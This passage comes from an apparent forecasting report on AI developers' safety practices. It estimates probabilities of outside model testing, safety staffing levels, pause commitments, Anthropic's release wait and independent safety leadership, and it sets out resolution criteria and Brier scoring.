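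The forecast for outside testing starts from the 59 percent estimate for stress tests, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Halving those odds, because testing can delay a release, gives each company a probability of about 42 percent. The halving is a judgement, since no study measures how much weight competition should get. The chance that all five companies would test is also 42 percent if they act together, but about 1 percent if they act independently. The estimate under lighter regulation is 15 percent, which assumes that companies copy one another a good deal. Under unchanged regulation, present laws and the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators, raise the estimate to 30 percent. The weighted average across the three scenarios is 43 percent, close to the 40 percent implied by the Metaculus question about 2029.

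The two staffing forecasts use Olson's count from March 2026. If the four companies doubled their workforce to about 22,000, they would need roughly 750 safety staff to keep the share at 3.4 percent. Heavier regulation would make a falling share less likely because it would require more testers, but the companies' commercial staff could still grow faster.

The estimate for pause commitments multiplies two probabilities. Under unchanged rules, there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that one of the four companies makes a new unqualified promise to pause, and a 25 percent chance that such a promise would then last until the end of 2028, which gives about 8 percent. Heavier regulation would put rivals under similar limits, raising each probability to perhaps 50 percent.

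Developers are much more likely to pause than to make firm promises to pause. OpenAI reportedly stopped a training run in 2026, and Anthropic restricted access to one of its models, although neither company had an unqualified promise to pause in force at the time. A developer that decides case by case can stop when the danger is obvious or when it would lose little by stopping, without committing itself to do the same in future.

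Anthropic's wait is a new test of whether a burdensome practice can last. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is already running a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit. Amodei has suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is more likely to last because it is much less of a burden than an indefinite pause and because Amodei has publicly associated himself with the idea. But the burden will grow as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, and rivals that do not wait will gain more from each delay.

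An independent head of safety would report directly to the board or one of its committees, as a bank's chief risk officer does, rather than to the executive in charge of research or products. No state law requires this. The White House accord calls for independent board oversight, but a board can oversee safety without having the head of safety report directly to it. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2026 when it merged safety into research.

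### How to resolve the forecasts and when to change them

| Outcome | How to resolve it | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Check the companies' websites. A framework counts if it names dangerous capabilities, tests and responses, and the company has reviewed it since January 2027. | A developer withdrawing its framework after a court or Congress voids SB 53 would lower it. |
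| Outside testing | Read the report published with each model. An outside organisation must have tested the final model, or a version close to it, for dangerous capabilities before public release. A missing report counts as no test. | A release without outside tests would lower it. A law that assigns evaluators to developers would raise it. |
| Number of safety staff | Repeat Olson's count as closely as possible, or use company figures with a similar definition. Cancel the forecast if neither is available. | Large dismissals would lower it. Published team sizes would make it more reliable. |
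| Share of safety staff | Divide the same count by total employees at the same date. | A hiring freeze outside safety teams would lower the chance of a falling share, and rapid growth in sales staff would raise it. |
| Pause commitment | Read the policies in force. The company must promise to stop training or deployment if safeguards are inadequate, with no exception for competitors' behaviour. | A new promise that survives a rival's major release would raise it. |
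| Actual pause | Require confirmation by the company or two independent news organisations, including the safety reason and the length of any delay. | Another confirmed pause in early 2027 would raise it. A year of dangerous findings without any delay would lower it. |
| Anthropic's wait | Use a published policy or a report by its embedded evaluators. A shorter wait, or an exception that Anthropic uses routinely, counts as no. | Anthropic writing the wait into a binding policy would raise it. A rival overtaking it would lower it. |
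| Independent head of safety | Use governance documents or filings that show the reporting line. A title alone does not count. | Boards appointing safety committees with their own staff would raise it. More mergers like OpenAI's would lower it. |

These rules leave some room for dispute, especially over who counts as safety staff and what counts as an outside test. Two people who do not work for the developers could independently resolve each forecast and publish any disagreement.

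The Brier score would then measure each forecast's error by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. An 8 percent forecast scores 0.0064 if the event does not happen and 0.8464 if it does, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Only the weighted average and the column for the scenario that occurs can be scored. Several outcomes depend on the same few companies, so one surprise, such as a merger or a disaster, could make many of the forecasts wrong together.
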